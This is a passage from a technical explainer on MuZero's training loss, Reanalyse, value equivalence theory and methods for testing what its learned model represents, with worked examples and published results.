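The loss measures errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies. It has no term for the latent state itself, so MuZero isn't trained to reconstruct the screen from that state or to match it to the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the model can represent a situation "in whatever way is relevant to predicting current and future values and policies".

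MuZero also never compares a predicted latent state with the one it computes when the next screen arrives. After a move, the dynamics function has produced one vector for the new situation, and the representation function produces another from the actual screen. The two vectors can be quite different as long as they lead to similar predictions of reward, value and policy. The dynamics function learns only from errors in those three predictions, as Hamrick and colleagues also point out. A readout fitted to latent states from real screens therefore may not work on the predicted states that the search uses.

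Another gap in the targets is that they exist only for actions the agent took. If the agent never opened a certain door, there is no reward target for opening it. The model will still predict a reward for that action, but only by generalising from other situations.

### Reanalyse: new targets for old games

A stored game keeps its observations and rewards, but its search results go out of date as the networks improve. If an early search gave most of its visits to a poor move, the learner would continue to train the policy prior toward that move. Stored search values also go out of date. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) notes that after the environment's rewards change, the value targets for situations the agent has not revisited stay the same.

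*Reanalyse* (spelled "Reanalyze" in the 2019 preprint) solves part of this by running new searches on old positions with the newest networks, without taking any actions in the game. The new visit counts replace the old policy target, while the observed rewards stay the same. In the 2019 version, 80% of the training updates used a new policy target, and a recent copy of the value network completed the value target in place of the stored search value.

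At the same time, Schrittwieser and colleagues also sampled each stored position twice on average instead of 0.1 times, shortened the value target from ten rewards to five, and cut the weight of the value loss to a quarter of its former value. They made these changes partly to keep the value function from overfitting to data that they now reused more often.

Old games are safe to use for policy targets, which depend only on the position and the new search. They are also safe for reward targets, because the reward for an action doesn't depend on why the agent took it. Value targets from old games are less reliable. If an old, weak version of the agent blundered two moves after a position, the value target for that position reflects the blunder, even though the current agent would avoid it.

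The designer could drop the old rewards and use only the new search value. When Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in 2021 with only 20 million frames per Atari game, the median score fell from 127% of a human tester's score to 115%. Observed rewards seem useful even when they come from an outdated policy, probably because relying on the agent's own estimates too early introduces a larger error.

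Reanalyse lets a designer replace fresh play with extra searches on stored games. The 2021 experiments held total computation fixed and varied the amount of play. The median score was 1332% with 2 billion frames per game, 1006% with 200 million and 127% with 20 million. The first tenfold cut in data lowered the median by about a quarter, and the second lowered it by almost seven-eighths.

At the extreme, the agent learns only from recorded games and never plays during training. In 44 of 46 Atari games, this version, MuZero Unplugged, did at least as well as the agent that produced the recordings. But Bista warns that search on a narrow dataset can make results worse, because the model may be wrong about actions that are rare in the data. Schrittwieser and colleagues also lost a surprising amount of time to mismatched action lists and damaged recordings. They advise first training a network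 to imitate the recorded actions and checking that its score matches published results.

### The results in 2019

MuZero's parity with AlphaZero in board games was the clearest evidence that this kind of training could produce a model good enough for planning. MuZero used a smaller network, with 16 blocks of layers per evaluation to AlphaZero's 20. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, then tested it with searches of up to 10 seconds. It still matched AlphaZero, which searched using the real rules.

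In Atari, the results depended heavily on how much the agent could play. On the scale below, 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester:

| Program | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (model-free) | 37.5 billion | 1921% | 4025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2041% | 4999% |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero with Reanalyse | 200 million | 731% | 2169% |

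At Atari's 60 frames per second, 20 billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play, and 200 million is about 39 days. The 731% score is no longer a record for 200 million frames. The same basic method reached 1006% in 2021 with a newer network design and optimiser, and later methods with extra training signals have made MuZero even more efficient.

Despite its high median score, MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and close to 0 in Pitfall and Venture. An agent that never finds a reward has only zeros as reward targets, so its training does not encourage it to represent the objects that would lead to one.

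In Atari, scores levelled off at about 100 simulations per move and fell slightly with much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go, where longer searches kept helping.

### Signs that training is going wrong

The total loss is a poor guide to whether training is working, because the targets change as the networks improve and a low average can hide errors that affect the search. Checking the value, reward and policy outputs separately is more useful.

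**Values drift away from real returns.** In Atari, a search value that is too high by 10 raises the value target by about 9.7. The network learns the inflated value, and later searches use it to make new targets. A designer can detect this by comparing predicted values with the discounted rewards the agent then collected in complete games. If predictions keep rising while returns do not, the agent is learning from its own errors. Bista recommends checking the range of the value targets, the scale of the rewards, the number of rewards in each target and the code that converts values to probabilities. Predictions stuck near 58,700 are another warning sign in MuZero's Atari version, because the compressed scale ends at 300, which corresponds to about that value.

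*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that MuZero's loss may not recover the correct values when the model samples random outcomes, even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. The model may sample heads when the real coin landed tails, and the loss then compares the value of one state with the return from the other. Over many tosses, this pulls both values toward 5.

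**Reward errors grow with depth.** An average over all five predicted steps can look good even when the first prediction is accurate and the fifth is nearly useless, so a designer should plot the error for each step. Steps with a nonzero reward should also be measured separately, because in a game where rewards are rare, a network that always predicts 0 will have a low average error. The measurements should extend past the fifth step, since the search can go deeper than the five steps used in training.

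Some growth in error with depth is normal. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that value errors also tend to increase with depth, but that the search reduces their effect by averaging many predictions. Averaging helps when some predictions are too high and others too low, but it will not remove the error if the model overrates every line of play that passes through a certain situation.

To test whether search helps, the same networks can play some games with search and some with the policy prior alone. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues found a steady advantage for search throughout training, and in Go the advantage was much larger. If search plays no better than the prior early in training, the visit counts give the prior nothing useful to learn from. Late in training, a small gap may only mean that the prior has become nearly as good as search. Across the tasks that Hamrick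 and colleagues tested, fully trained agents gained just 7.4 percentage points from searching.

When search doesn't help, Bista suggests checking the visit counts at the root. If nearly all visits go to one action from the start, the likely causes are a poor prior, too little noise or badly scaled values. If the rewards are accurate but planning still fails, the problem may be in the values deeper in the tree.

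Hamrick and colleagues found such a problem by replacing MuZero's search with one that tried every action in turn without using the prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator instead of the learned model. In the puzzle Sokoban, choosing the highest-valued of the five possible moves worked much worse than following the prior. The value estimates were probably unreliable for moves that the agent rarely made, and the prior had kept the search away from them.

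With little data, the networks can memorise the recorded games, and their scores can peak and then fall during training. In one of the 2021 experiments, MuZero Unplugged learned to swing up and balance a pole from only 40 recorded attempts. Its score peaked at 594 out of 1,000 but had fallen to 343 by the end of training. The training loss might keep improving during such a drop, but saving versions of the networks during training and testing each one in real play would reveal it.

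## Working out what the training loss requires the model to represent

MuZero's loss has no target for the latent state, so the state may leave out anything the networks don't need for their predictions, which in some tasks includes most of what a person would notice.

### A mine where diamonds score nothing

Suppose an agent moves through an endless mine. Every room has a seam of coal and one object on the floor, which the agent can see. The object is a diamond in one room out of ten and gravel in the others. The agent either digs coal, for a reward of 1, or takes the object, for a reward of 0. It then moves to the next room, and its choice does not affect what it finds there. The discount factor is 0.9.

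An agent that digs in every room has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 wherever it is. Each action then has the following return:

| Room | Action | Reward | Discounted value of the next room | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | Dig | 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 |
| Gravel | Take | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Diamond | Dig | 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 |
| Diamond | Take | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |

The rows for diamond rooms are the same as the rows for gravel rooms, so a model's representation function can give every room the same latent state. In such a model, the dynamics function returns that state after either action, with a predicted reward of 1 for digging and 0 for taking, and the prediction function gives the state a value of 10.

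All of these predictions match their training targets. If the value target uses ten observed rewards, those rewards contribute 6.51 and the search's value estimate for the tenth room after the current one contributes 0.349 × 10 = 3.49, for a total of 10. The search starts from the same latent state in every room, so it produces the same visit counts apart from random noise, and one policy prior fits them all. The predictions still match if exploration makes the agent take the object in a random tenth of the rooms, because the value falls to 9 in both kinds of room.

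The merged model has the lowest possible loss on these predictions, yet it contains no information about diamonds. It gives a readout the same vector in every room, so the readout's answer can't vary between rooms. At best, the readout could output a 10% chance of a diamond each time.

A small change to the rewards would rule out the merger. If taking a diamond brought a reward of 0.5, the agent should still dig, and the values and policy would stay the same. But the merged model could predict only one reward for taking an object. The best single prediction would be the average, 0.05, which is wrong in both kinds of room. The loss would penalise this error only if the agent sometimes took objects, since actions it never tries have no reward targets.

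### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a general way to state which differences a model may ignore. They start from the *Bellman update*. It takes any function *v* that gives each state a number, and returns for each state the expected next reward plus the discounted *v* of the state that follows:

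$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

A model has its own version of this update, which uses the model's rewards and next states instead of the real ones. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if the two updates agree for every policy and function in those sets:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

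The functions can be anything, including ones unrelated to reward. Suppose a model of the mine keeps the two kinds of room apart and gives the next room a probability *q* of holding a diamond. For the policy of always digging and a function that is 10 in every room, the update is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 whatever *q* is, so a model with *q* = 0.5 passes this test even though it has five times as many diamonds as the real mine. For a second function, which is 1 in diamond rooms and 0 in gravel rooms, the update is 1 + 0.9*q*. This is 1.09 in the real mine and 1.45 in the faulty model, so only a model with *q* = 0.1 passes.

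The class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets grow because each new policy or function adds equations that the model must satisfy and never removes any. Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast it shrinks. If the rewards are known, then with *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, the number of dimensions in which the model's transition probabilities can still vary is at most

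$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

where |*S*| is the number of states and |*A*| the number of actions. An environment with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 transition probabilities that can vary freely. Two policies and 5 functions reduce this to at most 100 dimensions, and two policies and 10 functions leave only the true model.

A function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set adds no new constraint. Similarly, one policy per action covers all policies, so "always dig" and "always take" also cover "take only diamonds". In the mine, those two policies and the two functions above determine every transition probability.

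A designer might want fewer constraints because a small network can't represent everything. Grimm and colleagues compared models of limited size on three simple tasks: moving around a grid of four rooms, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models of the same size trained to predict the next state. Training a model to predict everything spreads its capacity across all possible uses, so it can miss a value-equivalent solution even when the model is large enough to represent one.

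In this framework, MuZero's set of functions includes each probability in its value output and each output of its policy prior. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this variety may help explain why MuZero outperformed earlier methods that used a single value function, though they call their classification a conjecture. All of these functions concern future score or the choice of action, and in the mine, each has the same value in a diamond room as in a gravel room.

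### Proper value equivalence

If the set contains every policy and every function, only the true model is left, and the agent can ignore nothing. *Proper Value Equivalence* avoids this by dropping the choice of functions. A model is *properly value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives each of them the correct value in every state:

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

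The definition comes from applying the Bellman update repeatedly. The result approaches the policy's value from any starting function, so in the limit the definition depends only on the policies.

Many different models can meet this condition, even when it covers every possible policy. Suppose the mine had a north exit and a south exit, and rewards stopped at both. A model that swapped the exits would still give every policy the correct value, since both exits are worth 0. In the grid of four rooms, the researchers found a properly value-equivalent model with diagonal moves that the real grid does not allow. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the correct value.

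Such a model is good enough for optimal planning if the set includes all *deterministic* policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. If the model gives each of these policies its true value, the policy that is best in the model is also best in the environment. Leaving out even one policy can break this guarantee. A model that is correct only for "always dig" could predict a reward of 1,000 for taking gravel, and a planner that used it would then choose to take gravel.

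Proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies is sufficient for optimal planning, but the mine also shows that it isn't necessary. Under the policy "take only diamonds", a gravel room is worth 9.1 and a diamond room 8.1. A model that predicts this policy's values correctly has to tell the rooms apart, which the merged model can't do. But the merged model still leads the agent to dig everywhere, which is the optimal policy.

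### Where MuZero's loss fits in

*Proper Value Equivalence* argues that when MuZero reduces its loss, it also reduces a measure of how far its model is from proper value equivalence. The argument uses a simplified loss with squared errors, where *z* is the value target and *u* the reward signal:

$$\ell = \sum_k (z_{t+k} - v^k)^2 + \sum_k (u_{t+k} - r^k)^2$$

An average of squared errors is never smaller than the square of the average error. The expected loss is therefore at least the sum, over the unrolled steps, of the squared gap between the average outcome in the environment and the model's average prediction.

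The next step measures how far the model is from proper value equivalence. Take the true values of a policy, apply the model's Bellman update *K* times, and see how much they change. If the model is properly value equivalent for that policy, they don't change at all. If it isn't, the change can be no larger than a weighted sum of the same gaps in reward and value, because the update consists of *K* predicted rewards and a final value. Putting the two steps together gives

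$$C\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] \;\ge\; \lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \rVert^2$$

for some constant *C*. This makes the loss an upper bound: if it falls to zero, the error on the right must be zero too.

The derivation leaves out the policy loss and treats the search's value estimates as equal to the network's own. It also assumes that the value error in any state is at most a fixed multiple of the average over the states the agent visits. The researchers acknowledge ignoring many details of MuZero.

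Even with these assumptions, the bound covers only the behaviour policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. If an agent always digs, the model with the absurd reward for gravel would have zero loss. In practice, the search would soon try taking gravel, and the reward signal of 0 would correct the model. To cover more policies directly, the researchers stored past versions of the policy and also trained the model on their values. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score over 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames each.

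The bound also becomes less informative when outcomes are random. The agent can't predict a coin toss, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero, and the bound no longer rules out error. The model with the lowest loss might then not have the correct values.

### What the loss permits and what it forces

The merged mine shows that the loss *permits* a model that doesn't represent diamonds, but not that training will produce one. If the latent state had one extra number, 1 for a diamond and 0 for gravel, and the other networks ignored it, the predictions and their errors would be the same.

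A network may well keep some of this unneeded information. With random starting weights, it usually turns two different images into two different vectors. MuZero's loss has no term that pulls those vectors together, although its penalty on large weights slightly favors simpler solutions. The distinction may also be useful early in training. If the untrained agent happens to take diamonds and dig elsewhere, the rooms have values of 8.1 and 9.1, and the network has to tell them apart to predict those values. It may keep the distinction after the agent has learned to dig everywhere.

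The information could also disappear, especially if the network is small and the task needs its capacity for something else. Or it may be present in some latent states but not others. The representation function receives an image that shows the diamond, so the latent state of the current room can easily include it. The dynamics function has to produce a latent state for the next room, which the agent hasn't seen. That state could include at most the 10% chance of a diamond, and no training target requires even that. A readout might therefore work in the current room and fail one step into the search.

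The loss requires the model to distinguish two situations only where the difference affects its predictions. If the situations bring different rewards or call for different actions, and both appear in the training data, a model that merges them will have a higher loss than one that doesn't. Finding out which other distinctions a particular network has kept requires measurement.

### Bias from chance events

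*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proves that MuZero's loss has a general bias in random environments. In the earlier coin-toss example, this bias pulls the values of both outcomes toward 5.

The two values, which should be 0 and 10, don't move all the way to 5, because MuZero also trains the value of each real outcome from its own screen. If training on imagined outcomes and training on real ones have equal weight, and the model's coin matches the real one half the time, the value *a* of the worthless outcome settles where

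$$a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-10)^2$$

is smallest, which is at 2.5. The other value settles at 7.5. The two outcomes would then appear to differ by 5 when they really differ by 10.

The proof assumes that the model matches the environment's true dynamics and that the value network is flexible enough to represent the correct values. The bias appears whenever the correct values differ between possible outcomes, and it grows as they differ more. The bias is zero in the mine because every room has the same value.

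*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* later narrowed the claim to models that sample random outcomes. A random environment alone does not cause the bias. The original MuZero's deterministic dynamics function would return a single latent state for "after the toss". The average return from that state is 5, so a value of 5 is correct.

The same paper proves that a deterministic model can give the correct expected value one step ahead in a random environment. The proof assumes that the environment's transitions, the encoding and the value function are continuous, and that the encoding keeps different states distinct. It shows that such a model exists, but training may not find it. A correct average is also of limited use to an agent that has to act differently after each outcome, like the robot that should clean the living room only if the cat is asleep.

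The narrower claim makes one of the 2023 experiments harder to explain, because the experiment followed a design with a deterministic model, which is free of this bias according to the later analysis. Voelcker and colleagues added random noise to the actions of a simulated running humanoid. As the noise increased, the agent with MuZero's loss got worse faster than one with a related loss that trained the values separately. At the highest noise level, it did no better than a baseline whose model learned only to predict its own next latent state.

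An extra loss that all the agents used to stabilise training may be part of the explanation. It pulls each predicted latent state toward the average of the real ones, and the value of that average state generally differs from the average of the real states' values.

When a model samples outcomes, the uncorrected loss can also distort the model. Suppose a third state is worth 5. A model that flips a fair coin matches the real outcome half the time and is off by 10 the other half, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts the third state is off by 5 every time, so its average squared error is 25, and the loss favours it even though it is false.

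The correction samples several outcomes from the model, estimates the variance of their values, and subtracts that variance's contribution from the loss. In the example, the fair coin has a variance of 25, so both models now have a loss of 25. The corrected loss now favours neither model, because both predict the correct average. The correction restores value equivalence without requiring the model to represent the coin.

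Correcting the model's loss still doesn't guarantee the right value for each separate outcome. The paper therefore recommends training the values with an ordinary loss on real states. In tests, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on simulated humanoids but made less difference on simulated dogs.

### When an agent must contain a fuller model

Two groups of researchers have asked the opposite question: when do an agent's values or behaviour contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's dynamics?

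The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. The Bellman equation connects action values, rewards and dynamics, and reinforcement learning normally uses it to find the values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proposes *P-learning*, which instead takes the values, policies and rewards as given and searches for dynamics that satisfy the equation.

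In a deterministic environment, an action's value equals the reward for arriving at the next state plus the discounted value of being there. If no two states have the same sum, a list of every state's sum is enough to identify the next state from the action value.

Ties in value between states can prevent the environment's dynamics from being recovered from action values. In a maze where the only reward is for reaching the exit, all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so an action value can't show which of them comes next. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, almost every possible reward function avoids ties. A single reward function with rewards chosen at random from a continuous range would therefore be enough to recover the dynamics. But people tend to write reward functions that produce many ties, such as 1 for winning and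 0 for everything else.

A designer can break ties by adding a little random noise to the rewards, but the learned values must then be accurate enough to reflect the difference. Suppose the agent received an extra 0.01 for entering a diamond room. An action's value would then depend on the chance that the next room holds a diamond, but raising that chance from 0 to 1 would change the value by only 0.01. An error of that size in the learned values could hide the change.

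Random environments are harder to recover from action values, because a value of 5 could mean a certain 5 or a coin toss between 0 and 10. In general, recovering the transition probabilities requires action values for at least as many reward functions as there are states, for example one per state that rewards reaching it. Fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. A single reward function is not enough in general, even with the action values of every policy at every discount. Letcher and colleagues construct counterexamples for every number of states from four upward.

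Their experiments succeeded with fewer goals than the theory requires. They trained a model-free agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then extracted a model from its action values. The normalised error was 0.57 for the action values but 0.00012 for the extracted model. Policies trained entirely inside that model could also bring the joints to a target speed almost optimally, although the agent had never been rewarded for speed.

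The arm's speed affects the values of the position goals because it affects where the tip will be next. The object in a mine room has no effect on any future reward, so the agent's values would not depend on it.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use only the agent's behaviour. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

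Someone can then learn what the agent expects by giving it choices. In the mine, one could ask it to bet, through its first action, on whether more than *k* of the next 100 rooms will hold a diamond. Repeating the question with different values of *k* shows where the agent switches its bet, which reveals roughly how common diamonds are. Richens and colleagues prove that this kind of questioning recovers each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

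$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With *P* = 0.1, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. Longer goals make the estimate more accurate. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the estimate from the same agent could be off by 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so a capable agent need not represent rare events accurately. An agent that is competent only at next-step goals may provide no information about the probabilities.

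The results depend on these assumptions:

| Result | Environment | What the agent must provide | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letcher and colleagues, one reward function | Finite, deterministic, fully observed | Accurate action values, a known policy and known rewards without ties | The exact next state for each action |
| Letcher and colleagues, many reward functions | Finite, random, fully observed | The same for at least as many independent reward functions as states, apart from rare exceptions | The exact probabilities if the action values are exact |
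| Richens and colleagues | Finite, fully observed, with fixed dynamics, at least two actions, and every state reachable from every other | A deterministic policy that succeeds at a wide range of goals with several steps | Approximate probabilities, less reliable for rare events |

Letcher and colleagues extend some of their results to continuous states, but their theory doesn't cover environments that the agent observes only in part.

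MuZero as published does not meet these conditions in most of its uses. It learns from a single reward function, which usually gives many different outcomes the same reward, and in Atari its input is the screen instead of the full state. It also has no input for a goal, so it can't be given one that involves diamonds. An agent that could fetch a diamond on request would have to distinguish diamonds from gravel, because some of its goals would depend on the difference.

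Even for such an agent, Richens and colleagues prove only that its policy contains the information, which they recover by querying the policy on many goals. They don't show that the information is in any particular latent state, where a readout could use it.

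## Testing what a trained model has learned

MuZero's loss is compatible with many different models, so a designer has to test the model to find out which one a training run has produced. The agent's score is a poor substitute for testing the model, because an agent with a good policy prior can play well even if its model is inaccurate.

### Comparing predicted rewards with real ones

A direct test is to pick a state and a sequence of actions, carry out the actions in both the environment and the model, and compare the rewards. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, define the *value prediction error* over *h* steps as

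$$E = \left|\,\sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} u_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} r^k \right|$$

where *u* is the reward signal and *r* the predicted reward. The formula leaves out the value estimate at the end of the sequence, so it tests the representation and dynamics functions but not the value output.

Suppose an agent balancing a pole gets a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. A tester picks eight actions that make the pole fall after the sixth step. If the model predicts a reward of 1 for all eight steps, its error in total reward is 2 without discounting.

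He and colleagues trained 30 agents in the balancing task Cart Pole, 30 in the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 in the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable. The researchers first tested each model on its agent's own behaviour policy, where it should be most accurate. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with each extension, up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths to which the models had been unrolled in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their training data.

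This measurement can also hide errors, because it averages the differences over a policy's action sequences before taking the absolute value. If the model overrates one of two equally likely sequences by 2 and underrates the other by 2, the policy's measured error is zero, but a search comparing the two could still choose the wrong one.

He and colleagues therefore also tested individual sequences, including ones that the agent would almost never choose. They tried all 256 sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole, which has two possible actions, and every sequence of four in the other two environments. The less likely the behaviour policy was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This pattern held in all three environments and seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the agents' choices became more predictable.

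No sensible policy would follow many of those sequences, so large errors on them might not matter. To test more relevant policies, the researchers used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits how far planning can improve the agent, because a longer search won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

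Repeating these tests requires an environment that can return to a saved state, so that the tester can try many action sequences from the same starting point. This is usually impossible with a physical robot, so the tester can only check predictions for actions that the robot carries out. Those actions should include some that the robot would not normally choose.

### Searching without the policy prior

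If the model is less accurate for unusual actions, a search that tries those actions freely should do badly. He et al. tested this by replacing the policy prior with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They also replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model, so that errors in the value network could not affect the result. Then they ran the same search with the real environment in place of the model.

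| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | Partly works, but far worse than with the real environment | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| Policy prior | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations | No better than the prior alone |

Even in the two tasks where search with the policy prior helped, the improvement was much smaller than with the real environment.

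He and colleagues conclude that the policy prior both speeds up the search and keeps it where the model is accurate. The prior learns to imitate the behaviour policy, which collects the training data, so actions with a high prior are usually the ones the model has been trained on most.

Suppose a familiar action has a return of 1, which the model predicts correctly, and an unfamiliar action has a return of 0.2, but the model predicts 1.5. The search uses the pUCT formula, without normalisation or exploration noise, and starts with the familiar action. If the prior assigns the familiar action a probability of 99%, the bonus for the unfamiliar one is only about 0.09 after 50 simulations. Its score stays far below 1, so the search never tries it and the model's error does no harm. With a uniform prior, the search tries the unfamiliar action by the sixth simulation, receives the estimate of 1.5,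 and favours that action from then on.

The researchers checked this explanation in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Value prediction errors were smaller for the sequences the search tried under the policy prior than for those it tried under the uniform prior. However, if the unfamiliar action really had a return of 1.5, the policy prior would also keep the search from finding it.

The complete failures in Lunar Lander and Breakout should be interpreted with some caution. The search looked up to 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, while training had unrolled the models for 10 and 5 steps. Random playouts also take the model through unusual situations. An ordinary MuZero search would be less exposed to these errors because it stops at a new node and uses the value network. But it would have errors of its own. When Hamrick and colleagues removed the prior but kept the value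 network, performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator. Running one uniform-prior test with the value network and another with playouts would help a designer tell which component is at fault.

### Measuring how much play depends on the search

Turning the search off after training shows how much the finished agent relies on its model when it acts. The median loss of performance in Hamrick and colleagues' eight tasks was small, but the results for individual tasks varied widely:

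| Task | Score without search after training, as a percentage of the full agent's |
|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 100 |
| Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man | 97 |
| Cheetah, a simulated running robot | 95 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (Atari) | 93 |
| Sokoban | 88 |
| Humanoid, a simulated standing robot | 88 |
| 9×9 Go | 56 |
| Acrobot | 33 |

In Hero, the trained agent would score about the same with a useless model, so its score provides almost no evidence about the model's accuracy at that point. In Go and Acrobot, a high score is better evidence of an accurate model, because the agent needs search to reach it.

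The researchers also replaced the learned model with the real simulator in every task except Go. The median improvement over the original agents was only about 2 percentage points, even with 625 simulations per move. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, as its score more than doubled, but its simulator also contained information that the agent could not see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

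If replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator improves performance only slightly, the learned model may already be good, or the task may hardly require planning. Testing the agent in unfamiliar situations can help separate these explanations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on such mazes. A better model could not make up for a policy prior and values that did not generalise.

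### Comparing predicted and encoded latent states

MuZero's loss doesn't require a predicted latent state to match the one encoded from the real observation, and *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil et al., 2021) found that the two often differ.

Researchers trained MuZero agents on MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The true state is the car's position and velocity. The latent states had only 4 or 8 numbers, which were reduced to three dimensions for plotting. In the plots, the representation function had largely preserved the layout of positions and velocities, although it had stretched some parts and compressed others. It also placed states with similar values close together. MuZero had therefore learned much of the true state from reward alone, in a task where position and velocity determine how soon the car reaches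 the goal.

The researchers then plotted the same successful drive twice, once by encoding each real observation and once by unrolling the dynamics function from the start. The predicted latent states followed a different path from the encoded ones, in a completely different region of the latent space. The researchers saw this repeatedly in other runs.

Such a gap does not by itself make the predicted rewards, values and policies wrong. To test these predictions, de Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" the agents, giving them a real observation only once every so many steps and having them act on predicted latent states in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar with an observation every 10 steps, although training had unrolled their models for only 3 steps. When observations were less frequent, performance declined in every version except one, which had an extra loss that pulled predicted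 latent states toward encoded ones. That version could go 200 steps without an observation. These results come from a single run of each version.

The difference between states encoded from observations and states produced by the dynamics function matters more for a readout fitted only to encoded states than for the agent's own play, because MuZero trains its prediction function on both kinds of state.

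Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turned this comparison into a score called *latent rollout consistency*. They unroll the model for *H* steps, encode the real observations from the same steps, and calculate

$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2\big(\text{encoded state at } H,\ \text{predicted state at } H\big)$$

*R*² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared prediction error to the variance of the true values. A score of 1 (100%) means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means they are worse than that.

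In tests of three other world models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple control tasks, agents with inaccurate latent predictions could still earn high rewards. For example, one version of TD-MPC2 received a single screen image and the true velocities. On a task that involved swinging up and balancing a pole, it earned a reward of 865 with a consistency of 5% at 30 steps. A version that received the full physical state earned 878 with a consistency of 83%.

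The evaluation used actions from a random policy to cover many situations. Some of the inconsistency in agents trained on their own play may therefore be the same weakness on unfamiliar actions that He and colleagues found in MuZero. Also, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead doesn't need accurate predictions at 30 steps.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did not test MuZero. Their score would be harder to interpret for MuZero because, unlike DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, it does not train predicted latent states to match encoded ones. A low score could mean either that the model has lost information or that it represents the same information differently. Extracting a known quantity, such as the car's position, from both the predicted and encoded states would distinguish these two cases.

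### Decoding latent states into pictures

A decoder lets a person see what the model predicts. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* added a decoder to MuZero in 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, and trained the decoder together with the agent.

In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for positions from recent training games and remained clear after a few unrolled steps. By 20 steps, some were blurred. The decoded Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects. The decoder left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, even when decoding the latent state of the current screen. In both kinds of game, the decoded images were worse for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered.

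The researchers also decoded the nodes of a search tree in Gomoku. Legal positions were clear, while impossible ones, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point, were blurry. In one line of play, the search continued after Black had won, and White also got five in a row, but the model's value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end, which helps explain why searching beyond the end of a game does little harm.

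Averaging over many nodes reduced the value errors in Go and Gomoku but not in Pong, where the errors were consistently in the same direction but limited in size. Increasing the number of simulations into the thousands improved play in Go and Gomoku, made no difference in Pong, and worsened play in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, where errors in the unrolled values may have accumulated.

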